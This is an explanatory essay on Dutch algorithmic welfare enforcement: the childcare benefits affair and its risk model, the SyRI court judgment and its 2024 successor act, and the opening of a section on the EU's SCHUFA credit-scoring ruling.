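In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, tax officials made parents repay whole years of support because of small gaps in their paperwork. The highest Dutch court for such cases held for years that the law required full repayment, whereas Australian tribunal members mostly ruled against Robodebt. The affair brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Early accounts put the number of wrongly accused families at about 20,000. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to official answers to questions from members of the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026).

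### Advance payments and full repayment

Dutch parents who work or study can claim an allowance towards the cost of a registered crèche or childminder. The share it covers falls as income rises. From 2005 a department of the tax authority, now a separate benefits agency, paid the allowance every month based on the parents' own estimates and set the final amount after the year ended. A parent who got a pay rise or used fewer hours than planned could therefore end up in debt without having done anything wrong. The poorest families received the largest share, so they had the most to repay despite having the least money.

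An act on income-related benefits, also from 2005, made recipients liable for the whole of any sum the department reclaimed. The department also required parents to prove that they had paid the entire cost of the care, including their own share, and parents who could prove only part of it lost the right to the entire allowance.

Suppose that care costs €11,000 in a year, the allowance is €10,000 and the parent pays the remaining €1,000. At a check, the parent can document payments of only €10,900. In proportion, the allowance should cover ten-elevenths of the proven cost:

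€10,900 × 10,000 / 11,000 = €9,909

The parent received €10,000 and so repays €91. Under the all-or-nothing reading, the parent repays the full €10,000, about 110 times as much. The missing €100 might be due to one lost receipt. If the parent lost a receipt like that in each of three years, the debt under this reading would be €30,000.

The department often collected by withholding a family's other benefits, such as rent allowance. It also labelled some parents in its systems as showing "intent or gross negligence", which could stop them from getting a personal repayment plan or an out-of-court debt settlement. The label is still causing disputes. In November 2026 the Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for these cases, heard the case of a woman whom the agency had refused a payment for wrongly labelled parents. The agency said it had found no label. According to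 the Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026), the court ruled that when the file contains nothing on repayment plans, the agency must explain which systems it searched and how.

### How software chose parents for checks

In 2013, news reports that gangs had collected Dutch benefits in the names of Bulgarians led members of parliament to demand tougher checks. That year the department began using a program it called a risk classification model. The program was trained on past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and it scored new applications and changes for their risk of error. Staff then checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. They saw the score but not the reasons for it, so they began each check suspecting an error without knowing why.

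The Dutch data protection authority found that from March 2016 to October 2018 one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The department needed to know whether a foreign applicant lived legally in the country, but it could have checked this without treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

This did so much damage because of the all-or-nothing rule. Suppose 30% of parents, whatever their nationality, have some small gap in their papers, and staff check 5% of Dutch nationals and 10% of everyone else. Then 1.5% of Dutch nationals and 3% of the others lose their allowance. Parents without Dutch nationality are twice as likely to end up with a ruinous debt, even though both groups keep equally good records. If the program then learns from the errors staff have confirmed, foreign applicants are over-represented among those errors, and the program raises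 their scores again. Amnesty International warned of this feedback loop in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*.

The model selected only some of the victims. A special team targeted childminder agencies that it suspected of fraud and stopped the allowances of many of their clients at once, without first looking at each family. Parents could not appeal either kind of selection, because Dutch law treats the choice of whom to check as preparation for a decision. They could appeal only against the stopped allowance or the demand for repayment.

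### The court that upheld the rule

Parents who appealed within the six-week time limit had a claim, a defendant and a court with full power to cancel the debt. The remedy failed at only one point. The Council of State held that a parent who could not prove the full cost had no entitlement, and that the department then had to reclaim the entire sum. On this reading, the €10,000 debt was lawful.

Under the general principle of proportionality in Dutch administrative law, the harm a decision does to a person may not be out of proportion to the decision's purpose. But the principle applies only where an authority has a choice, and the court considered that the statute gave the department none. The judges also could not strike the statute down, because Article 120 of the Dutch constitution forbids them to test acts of parliament against the constitution, as van Vugt explains in *Netherlands*.

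On 23 October 2019 the court changed its position. It held that parents who had proved part of the cost kept a proportionate part of the allowance, and that the department had to weigh the consequences for the family before reclaiming money. According to a 2021 article on Verfassungsblog, this came only after years of strict application of the rules, during which thousands of families had suffered severe financial, psychological and family problems.

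The earlier rulings also blocked claims in the civil courts. Dutch civil judges must treat an administrative decision as lawful if the person did not appeal within six weeks or if the administrative court upheld it. So a parent who lost her home over the €10,000 could not simply sue the state for the value of the home, whether she had missed the deadline or had appealed to the Council of State and lost.

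The Council of State's rulings were public, unlike the Australian tribunal's decisions on averaging, and they guided the department and the district courts in every later case. A few lower courts tried to depart from the strict interpretation, but the Council of State upheld it. A top court's ruling is the most powerful way to correct systemic errors in this area of law, but these rulings spread the error to all later cases.

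### A warning without force

In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), a report on 232 families who used a childminder agency in Eindhoven. The department had stopped their allowances in 2014 because it suspected fraud at the agency, and many of the parents then waited far too long for an answer to their objections. Van Zutphen called the treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended an apology and compensation.

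Unlike the Australian ombudsman, whose favourable finding helped Robodebt restart that same year, the Dutch ombudsman got the facts right. But he could not order anyone to pay. The parents in the Eindhoven group were promised compensation only after November 2019, when an advisory committee led by Piet Hein Donner, a former vice-president of the Council of State, recommended it.

In March 2017 one of the department's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, also advised that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the public did not see her memo until 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of the recovery operation.

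### Fines for discrimination

In July 2020 the data protection authority reported three breaches in the department's handling of nationality data. The department had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it did not need, had used nationality in the risk model, and had used it to look for organised fraud. The authority called the processing unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

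Both fines moved money from one part of the state to another, and none of it went to parents. The first fine would have come to about €63 each if divided among the 43,753 recognised victims. Parents could in principle have sued for compensation under data protection law, but they would first have had to learn that the model had scored them.

Data protection law would not have addressed most of the harm in any case. It could prohibit using nationality to choose whom to check, but the benefits act determined the size of the debt. If the department had removed the nationality indicator in 2016, staff would have checked different parents, and a Dutch national with a missing receipt would still have owed €10,000.

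The government later gave the authority a department to coordinate the oversight of algorithms. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain*, a master's thesis written in cooperation with that department, Segeren (2024) found that the department had no formal powers and relied on informal methods.

### The state's immunity from prosecution

In May 2020 the Ministry of Finance reported its own tax authority to the public prosecutor for suspected discrimination and a form of extortion in which an official demands money he knows is not due. In January 2021 the prosecutors announced they would not open a criminal investigation.

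The tax authority is part of the Dutch state, which is immune from prosecution. The Supreme Court established this immunity in 1994, in a case about a fuel leak at the Volkel air base, reasoning that ministers answer to parliament for what the state does. A bill to end the immunity failed in the Senate in 2015.

The immunity does not protect individual officials in the same way, but the prosecutors found too little evidence against any of them. The extortion offence fit poorly because it requires an official to know that the money is not owed, and until October 2019 the highest court had been holding that parents did owe it. The court's own rulings were therefore part of the reason criminal law failed.

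### Parliament and the other bodies

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee led by Chris van Dam published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The committee concluded that the department had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also blamed the legislature, which had passed the 2005 acts, for rules too rigid to do justice to individual cases, and the administrative courts for neglecting their task of protecting citizens. The government resigned four weeks later.

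A second committee, with the stronger powers of a formal parliamentary inquiry, looked at Dutch fraud policy more widely. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), found that parliament, government and judges had all failed, and warned that it could happen again.

Each body had a respectable reason to leave the correction to another. Tax officials could cite the court, which had approved the rule. The judges based the rule on the statute, which only parliament could change. Members of parliament depended on ministers for information, which often came late or incomplete, and could assume that judges would deal with unfair cases. The Ombudsman needed a minister to accept his advice. The prosecutors' immunity rule was based on the idea that parliament would hold ministers to account. The data protection authority dealt only with data.

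The Council of State never declined a case, and officials, prosecutors and civil judges had to work with its rulings. These bodies were therefore not simply waiting for one another to act, as bodies do in Buzbee's regulatory commons. Because the regimes all took the meaning of the benefits act from the same rulings, one mistake made several of them ineffective at once. They were not the independent backups that Landau had in mind.

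### Harsh by choice, or softened too late

In 2021 parliament asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, why power and countervailing power had worked so badly that citizens were crushed between them, and whether Dutch administrative justice was sufficient (Venice Commission, 2021). Based on a leaked draft, DutchNews reported in *Council of Europe slams the Netherlands over benefit scandal failings* (2021) that legislation, implementation and case law all needed an overhaul. The commission found serious and systemic failings in all branches of government, but according to the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) it also thought that the mechanisms of the rule of law had eventually worked. A critic on Verfassungsblog, in *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021), found the opinion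 evasive.

Blaming every branch does not settle how much of the blame belongs to the judges. On one view, parliament chose a harsh law and the court did its duty by applying it. Parliament had decided to pay millions of people in advance, wanted simple rules for getting money back, and called for more severity in 2013. It could have amended the act in any year but did so only after the court had changed its position. On this view, judges who soften a statute because they dislike its results make a decision that voters have given to parliament, and Article 120 reflects that concern.

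The weak point in this defence is how it calculates the €10,000 debt. The act obliged a parent to repay the whole of an overpayment, but that does not settle how large the overpayment is. In the example, it is €91. To reach €10,000, the department and the court had to add that a missing €100 cancelled the entitlement to everything else. No provision of the act spelled out this interpretation, and the court abandoned it in 2019 although the wording of the act had not changed.

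The Dutch constitution also lets judges set aside a statute that conflicts with a binding treaty, and the European Convention on Human Rights requires a fair balance when a state takes someone's property. Under Supreme Court case law from 1989, judges may decline to apply a statutory rule in circumstances that parliament had not considered. That exception is narrow, and a judge in 2012 could have doubted whether it applied to a problem as ordinary as incomplete receipts.

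In a review of its rulings published in November 2021, the judicial division of the Council of State accepted that it had kept to its strict line for too long, and its chairman apologised. That month the head of the data protection authority said that the court was guilty of discrimination, as DutchNews reported in *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). That charge is harder to sustain. The all-or-nothing rule applied to every nationality, and the discrimination that the authority had proved lay in the selection, which did not come before the court as a separate decision.

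The parliament of 2005 is therefore mostly responsible for the system of advances and the lack of a hardship clause. But officials and judges largely caused the jump from €91 to €10,000, and an earlier ruling could have prevented most of it. That ruling would not have helped parents whose allowances officials had stopped on suspicion alone, or whose files reached the court with documents missing.

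### The recovery operation

None of the existing regimes could compensate for what had happened, so the state created a new one. In December 2020 the government promised every recognised victim a flat €30,000. A recovery act followed in 2022, which also covers debts, practical help from local councils and payments to the children. Parents did not need to prove that an official had lied or been careless. This is the scheme's great advantage over Robodebt, where the larger settlement had to wait for evidence of what officials knew.

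Nearly 70,000 parents applied for compensation. Officials gave each application a quick first test and then a full assessment, and had almost finished the full assessments by the end of 2025. The first test rejected 14,805 parents who were later recognised as victims in the full assessment, about a third of all those recognised. About 60% of recognised victims received the €30,000 minimum, and the average payment was about €40,400.

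Parents who have lost a house or a business now have several routes for claiming further damages. The original committee for actual damage investigated each claim separately and had about 9,000 parents in its queue. In July 2026 Palmen told parliament that the committee would have needed at least another ten to twenty years, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). Van Dam, this time as a government adviser, had recommended in January 2025 that the state replace case-by-case calculation with fixed amounts for most people.

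| Route for further damages | How it sets the amount | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for actual damage | Investigates each loss | Average of €26,000; the government is moving its queue to other routes |
| SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien | The parent tells the story, and staff apply fixed amounts | Average of €72,937; about 300 claims settled a month in September 2026 |
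| MijnHerstel, the ministry's online desk | The parent reports what happened, and staff apply the same fixed amounts | About 75 signed agreements by July 2026 |
| Individual calculation | The parent must make both the cause and the amount of the loss plausible | New route since late September 2026 |

The averages for the committee and the foundation come from the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). They do not prove that the foundation pays nearly three times as much for the same loss, because parents chose their route and may have differed in how much they had lost. But the foundation's higher average helps explain why parents want to use it. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), four out of five choose the foundation, although the online desk can make an offer after a month and the foundation takes three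 times as long. Many of these parents lost a great deal over a form, and understandably prefer to tell their story to a person.

The state had spent about €6.9 billion on the affair by the end of 2025 and has budgeted €11.3 billion, or about €258,000 for each recognised parent. Only about €1.7 billion of the money spent had gone on the flat payments and the full assessments.

Fixed payments also reach people who may not qualify. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The dispute concerns parents whose allowance the department had stopped because they did not answer its letters. If the department could not show that it had sent the letters, this could count in the parent's favour. Records of sent letters have since turned up. Palmen called NRC's report incorrect and incomplete. She wrote that such a record shows only that a standard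 letter was sent, not whether or how the parent responded, and that recognition often rested on several grounds.

Palmen is right that the records cannot settle an individual case. But this also means nobody can say how many parents were overcompensated, and she has refused to find out because that would mean repeating the assessments and frightening people who had been promised the matter was closed. After what the state had done to parents over missing papers, her refusal is defensible. But it leaves an odd difference between parents, because the agency still uses the same records against those who object or go to court and ignores them for those who accepted the first decision.

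### Late decisions and the court's answer

The agency has been unable to keep to the time limits in the recovery act. By the end of 2025, administrative courts had ordered it 17,937 times to decide by a certain date, and it had missed the date in 14,083 cases, almost four in five. Another 8,703 objections were waiting for a decision. The law allows the agency 12 weeks to decide an objection on which a committee advises, and one extension of six weeks, but the committee's advice alone took 21 weeks on average.

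Normally a court attaches a daily penalty to such an order, which the agency pays to the parent. In June 2026 the Council of State set the penalty for late decisions on further damages at zero. A district court disagreed in July and kept imposing penalties, but the Council of State confirmed its ruling on 2 December. About 16,000 parents were then still waiting for a decision on actual damage, and in mid-August the agency was working on only 2,770 of their claims. According to the Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026), judges know that the agency cannot decide within two weeks but still order it to, because the law gives them no alternative while no realistic period can be established. The agency will owe no penalty on these claims until at least 3 June 2027.

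The court's reasoning is sound but incomplete. A penalty is meant to make an agency act faster, and an agency that cannot do so will only spend time and money on the penalties. The judges also accepted that their ruling is in tension with effective legal protection, and they kept a penalty of €100 a day, up to €15,000, for late decisions on objections. Yet parents once lost a full year's allowance if they could not produce a receipt in time, while the agency now pays nothing for missing deadlines covered by the zero penalty. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems and advised challengers to treat carrying out a victory as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. The zero penalty removes one of the few kinds of pressure that parents had.

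The government still aims to compensate every parent by the end of 2027. According to Palmen in Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), the foundation must settle at least 675 claims a month, over twice its current rate. At 300 a month, the 7,250 claims it had in July would take two years. Parents wait 180 days before it takes up their claim, according to figures that the member of parliament Moinat put to the government in September in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports that a bill sent to parliament in October would set clearer steps and deadlines for help from local councils and bring the terms for parents abroad into line. About 1,700 parents in 45 countries receive such help. Some of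 them may lose local benefits because of their compensation, since the Dutch rules that protect it do not apply abroad.

### The children

Statistics Netherlands also counted more than 1,600 children of recognised victims whom the authorities had placed in care between 2015 and 2021. A juvenile court decides whether to remove a child by considering whether the child is safe and developing well. The judge may see unpaid rent, an eviction and exhausted parents, but has no reason to ask whether the tax authority was right to reclaim the money. An error under benefits law could thus enter a child protection case as an established fact about the family.

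It is uncertain how often the affair led to child protection measures. In 2022 Statistics Netherlands compared the victims with similar families and found no sign that the affair had made such measures more likely on average. Victims were often poor or single parents, who face these measures more often anyway. The average does not rule out that debt was the deciding factor in particular families, which only a review of the individual files could show. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that parents and children were angry that the authorities would not reassess all the files for now, although the families had been promised this. According to 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), the government has instead reported on measures for the young people concerned, which it announced after a committee led by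 Mariëtte Hamer published *Erfenis van onrecht* ("Legacy of injustice").

The recovery act gives victims' children a fixed payment. In November 2026 a court in The Hague had to decide whether the state owed more to the children of one mother. The department had reclaimed large sums from her for 2007 and for every year from 2011 to 2017, partly by cutting her other benefits. The state had accepted liability to the mother but argued that this gave her children no claim.

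The judges agreed with the state's main point, that the rules the department had broken protect the parent who applies for the allowance, not her children. But Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the court found the state had breached an unwritten duty of care, because the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires governments to weigh children's interests and the family's financial distress had been foreseeable. The court called the case exceptional and stressed that other victims' children could not rely on the ruling as a general rule. It has not yet set the amount of compensation, and it urged the two sides to settle.

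## SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system stopped in court

On 5 February 2020, less than four months after the Council of State gave up the all-or-nothing rule for childcare benefits, the Hague District Court ended another government anti-fraud programme. Systeem Risico Indicatie (System Risk Indication), or SyRI, linked the records that public bodies held on the residents of a district and picked out people to investigate. Four organisations sued, but no one whom SyRI had picked out did. The court held that the law behind the system breached the right to private life.

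### How the system picked people out

Dutch agencies had been comparing their files for years. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, officials in 65 municipalities compared water bills with what people on social assistance had said about their living arrangements. An amended act gave these comparisons a firmer legal basis from January 2014. Municipalities, the tax authority, the benefits agencies, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could form an alliance and ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI for them.

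The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes how SyRI worked. The agencies sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau (Information Bureau), a foundation that replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. The bureau ran the combined files through a risk model, a set of indicators that each carried points, with more points for rarer circumstances. It then decoded the records of people, companies and addresses that scored above a cut-off and passed them to the labour inspectorate. Analysts there removed what they considered false alarms, and the minister sent the agencies a risk report on each remaining case.

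Suppose the cut-off is 10 points, an invented figure like the scores that follow. A woman receives social assistance as a single person but a healthcare allowance as a married one, and this mismatch scores 6 points. Her bank balance has also risen sharply within a year, which scores 5. With 11 points she becomes a "potential hit". She may be hiding a husband and savings, or she may have recently separated and received her share of the money from selling the house.

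The law allowed 17 categories of data, including taxes, debts, fines, housing, education, pensions and health insurance status. The state used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* (Wieringa, 2023) reconstructed what happened in the five projects under the new law.

| Project | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven | 2015 | Staff largely worked around SyRI in half of the investigation, partly because of poor data, and did not use it in the other half |
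| Rotterdam, Afrikaanderwijk | 2016 | The city cancelled it after a month for lack of capacity |
| Capelle aan den IJssel | 2016 | SyRI found nothing that other methods had missed, and officials pursued none of its leads |
| Haarlem, Schalkwijk | 2018 | The city cancelled it in 2019, citing lack of time |
| Rotterdam, Bloemhof and Hillesluis | 2018 | The mayor cancelled it in July 2019 after protests by residents and a trade union |

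In June 2019 the newspaper De Volkskrant reported that SyRI had not detected a single case of fraud.

The state never disclosed how the system reached its results. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, the state kept secret the risk model, the algorithm that applied it, and the method analysts used to look for connections between hits. It refused to give this information to parliament, and later to the court.

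### Why the people it flagged could not easily sue

The law did not require anyone to tell residents that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report named them. The minister announced each project in the official gazette, which few residents are likely to read. A municipality could choose to send letters, as happened in Bloemhof and Hillesluis. People could ask to see the register of risk reports if they knew it existed, but the ministry could keep an entry for no more than two years. The data protection authority had advised in 2012 that the state should inform people listed in the register.

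Someone who did find out about a risk report had little to appeal against. The report was only a step towards a decision, like the selection of parents for checks in the childcare benefits affair. It did not stop a benefit, and an agency could not impose a sanction based on the report alone. A person could appeal once an agency had cut or reclaimed a benefit, but that dispute would mostly concern what investigators had found rather than why they had investigated. To challenge the score itself, the person would have needed the indicators, which were secret.

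Two well-known writers sued as individuals, but the court rejected their claims without considering the merits. They had given no facts to show that SyRI had processed their data, and it was not enough that the law could apply to almost anyone's data. A resident of Bloemhof with a letter from the city might have done better. Without such a letter, an individual had to prove that SyRI had processed their data, a fact the state knew but did not have to reveal.

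### How organisations brought the case

At the end of 2016 a coalition of privacy and civil rights groups requested SyRI's documents under freedom of information law. The request covered 113 documents. The ministry released 12 in full and 52 in part, some with little more than the title legible. Of the 49 it withheld, it considered 19 to be about something else, and six were already public. The audit reports and privacy assessments that could have shown whether the system was proportionate stayed secret. In March 2018 the coalition sued the state.

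Dutch civil law lets an association or foundation go to court for interests that its own articles commit it to protect. The court accepted four organisations on this basis:

- NJCM, the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, which works for human rights;
- Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, a civil rights network;
- Privacy First, which promotes the privacy of all citizens of the Netherlands;
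- an umbrella body for psychotherapists and their patients.

The state disputed only the umbrella body's standing, objecting that SyRI could not process medical data. The court replied that other data, such as records of a return to work, might concern the patients. The court turned away the National Client Council, which represents people on benefits, because the council had no legal personality and so could not sue. The trade union federation FNV joined in support without making claims of its own.

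None of the four organisations had to name a resident whom SyRI had harmed, but the remedies they could seek were limited. Under the rules for suits begun before 2020, an organisation could ask a court to declare conduct unlawful or forbid it, but could not claim damages for the people it represented. Parliament has since lifted that ban.

The coalition also wanted publicity, and Wieringa reports that it brought in the two writers partly because television programmes would invite them. They were therefore useful even though their own claims failed. Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief. According to the American Society of International Law, he warned of threats to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society".

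### The court's reasoning

Article 120 ruled out a test against the Dutch constitution, so the court tested the SyRI law against a treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A state may interfere with this right only if the interference has a basis in law, serves one of the aims listed in the article and is "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition requires a fair balance between the public interest and the interests of the people affected.

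Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life but disagreed about how seriously. The organisations called it a dragnet, while the state described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The court could not check the state's description because the state had not disclosed the model. It accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law did not rule it out. It also found that a risk report had a significant effect on the person it named. Several agencies could use the report, as could the police on request, and the person might not know it existed.

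The court did not decide whether the law was clear enough to be a proper legal basis. It followed the European Court of Human Rights, which had left the same point open in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case about police storage of fingerprints and DNA.

The court accepted the state's aim, agreeing that fraud threatens support for social security and that the state should use new technology against it. The state estimated welfare fraud alone at between half a billion and one billion euros. The organisations did not dispute the figure but argued that SyRI had produced nothing. The court answered that the legislature did not have to establish beforehand that the system would work. That was generous to the state, because reports on the two completed projects had already shown how little SyRI contributed by the time of the hearing in October 2019.

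The court decided the case on the question of fair balance. It started from the principle in the *Marper* judgment that a state pioneering a new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. It interpreted Article 8 in light of three principles from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law: transparency, using data only for a stated purpose, and using no more data than necessary.

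The court then found several faults in the law. The law did not disclose which facts indicated fraud, how the model combined them or how anyone had validated it. Without this information, a person could hardly contest a report. It was also impossible to tell whether the model linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, a risk the court took seriously because the state had used SyRI only in problem districts. The analysts' check for false alarms did not solve these problems, since their method was also secret.

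The other faults concerned the amount of data. The court found it hard to imagine a type of personal data that SyRI could not process. Each agency judged only whether its own files were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined data before a project started. The steering group that advised the minister was made up of bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding.

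Secrecy decided the case because Article 8 requires the state to justify its interference. The secrecy that had protected SyRI from the people it flagged therefore left the state unable to defend the law. In an ordinary claim for damages, missing information hurts the claimant instead, because the claimant must prove the wrong.

The state argued that it had to keep the model secret because people who knew the indicators could adapt their behaviour. This argument has some force for an indicator such as a rising bank balance, since a fraudster could keep the money elsewhere. The court did not insist on publication. It said that the law did not provide for insight into the model "or at least" other legal safeguards to make up for the lack of insight. An independent inspector with full access to the model might have been enough, but the law provided only for general supervision by the data protection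 authority afterwards.

### What the court left undecided

The GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The organisations argued that sending a risk report was such a decision, because removing false alarms did not amount to real human involvement. The state denied this and said the exceptions would apply in any case. The court agreed that the report had a significant effect but did not decide whether it met the rest of the definition, because the Article 8 ruling did not depend on it. The European Union's top court considered a closely related question in the SCHUFA case three years later.

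The judges also did not rule on the Convention's rights to a fair trial and to an effective remedy. The right to an effective remedy was the one most directly at stake for people who could not find out about their own reports. The court found a risk of discrimination but did not decide whether SyRI had discriminated.

The court's decision to rely on the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights rather than the more detailed GDPR surprised some lawyers. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that the court did so because a human right sounds more convincing, because the organisations had concentrated on Article 8, and because this avoided a dispute over whether some fraud investigations fall outside the GDPR. They also found that the judgment wrongly treats the Convention as protecting personal data at least as well as European Union law does. They thought this mistake was unlikely to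 matter in practice and considered the court's reasoning solid. The government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal, so no higher court has reviewed that reasoning.

### What the ruling changed

Formally, the court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding only for the four organisations and the people whose interests they represent. Since Privacy First represents all citizens of the Netherlands, this covered nearly everyone, and the government stopped using SyRI. One judgment thus stopped the whole system, which hundreds of Australian tribunal rulings had not done for Robodebt.

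The judgment gave individuals no redress. When the organisations asked for the models used in Eindhoven and Capelle, the court referred them to a separate administrative procedure. They had also asked the state to destroy all the data it had collected, but the court considered this request too general and too dependent on individual circumstances for a collective case. The court did not require anyone to trace, notify or compensate the people named in risk reports. The only money it awarded was €3,250.51 for legal costs.

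It is hard to say how much redress these people were owed. Officials in Capelle followed up no leads, so the harm there was probably limited to the intrusion. Someone who was investigated elsewhere would have a stronger complaint, but could learn of the report only by asking for it in time.

The judgment also did not stop other systems. The court found nothing wrong with the general provision that lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud, and it said that risk profiles by themselves do not breach Article 8. The tax authority's model for childcare benefits was separate and had a different legal basis. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that other fraud-detection systems might survive a legal challenge if the state were more open about them.

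### The 2024 act on data-sharing partnerships

The government said in 2020 that it wanted to learn from the case and build a new system. It was already pursuing a broader bill on data sharing. In the title of a 2021 article, the legal scholar Gantchev described the bill as SyRI's legal successor, "old wine in new bottles". Parliament passed the bill in June 2024, and it took effect on 1 March 2025, according to ICTRecht's *What does the Data Processing by Partnerships Act mean for involved organisations?* According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it would apply from that date to four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, financial crime, hidden assets and complex cases involving crime and care.

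The comparison between SyRI and the *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (Staatsblad, 2024) is only partly fair. The act concentrates on serious crime, and its text addresses many of the court's objections. The partnerships it covers had long worked together without a clear legal framework.

| What the court objected to in SyRI | What the 2024 act provides |
|---|---|
| No one outside could know the indicators or the model | A partnership that analyses data automatically must explain its patterns and indicators, or other underlying logic, to the public |
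| No one could verify the method | The act bans algorithms whose results people cannot trace and check |
| No body reviewed the whole data set in advance | A committee must assess whether new or changed processing is lawful, though the participants set it up and it only advises |
| Weak supervision afterwards | Regular privacy audits, with copies to the data protection authority |

A human must also check the result of an automated analysis before it leaves the partnership. According to the government's reply in Staatscourant (2024), only one of the four partnerships, the Criminal and Unaccountable Assets Infobox (iCOV), may analyse data automatically. iCOV's reports help to trace hidden or untaxed assets.

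In other respects the act goes further than the SyRI law. Private parties may take part, and a partnership may keep personal data for up to five years, compared with two under SyRI. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reports that people receive a notice when the partners exchange their data, which would fix the first problem SyRI's targets faced, the lack of notice. It also reports that the FNV and the National Client Council fear a new benefits affair, and that the data protection authority opposed several drafts. A further act, Staatsblad's *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), guarantees parliament a role in designating more partnerships. Parliament had passed the SyRI law without debate, despite objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State's advisers.

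### A working backup or a narrow win

Of these cases, SyRI best supports Landau's defence of overlap. The privacy regulator's warnings failed, parliament paid no attention, and people could not challenge a risk report through administrative appeals. A court then stopped the system on human rights grounds. It could do so because the treaty ranks above the statute, so the judges did not have to accept the statute's terms. In the childcare benefits affair, by contrast, one reading of the benefits act constrained several bodies. The right of organisations to sue was just as important, because no victim had to know what had happened.

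The judgment looks like a smaller success because it came six years after the law took effect, when every project had already ended or been cancelled. Privacy First, which has an interest in saying so, credits pressure from the lawsuit for the decisions of Rotterdam and other municipalities to stop in 2019. This is plausible for Rotterdam, since Wieringa also found that people informally cited media and public pressure, but Haarlem gave lack of time as its reason. The state also lost little by giving up a tool that had found so little fraud. A government that relied on its system would have had more reason to appeal, and a higher court might have left the legislature more freedom.

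The SyRI ruling is also limited because it relied on the system's secrecy. Robodebt's averaging takes one sentence to explain, and the Council of State published its rulings on full repayment of childcare benefits. A judge applying the SyRI reasoning to either would have found no secret model to object to, and would have needed another ground to call the balance unfair. SyRI therefore shows that organisations can stop a hidden system before anyone proves an injury, but it is much weaker evidence that they could stop a harmful system whose rules are public.

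## SCHUFA and decisions split between two companies

In the SyRI case, the Dutch state both held the secret model and acted on its results. In consumer credit, one company usually holds the model and another acts on its results. SCHUFA, a private German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the result to banks and other businesses, which then decide whom to accept.

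*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) judgment that lawyers call the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. The woman, known in court papers as OQ, asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete some that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it would not name the factors or their weights, which it treated as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

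The lender made the decision but could not have supplied the rest of the explanation, because lenders generally receive a score without knowing how the bureau arrived at it. The bureau knew the reasons but said it had not decided anything.

In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, the state where SCHUFA is based. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU in October 2021 how to interpret the law.

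### Article 22 and the right to information

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still use such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result.

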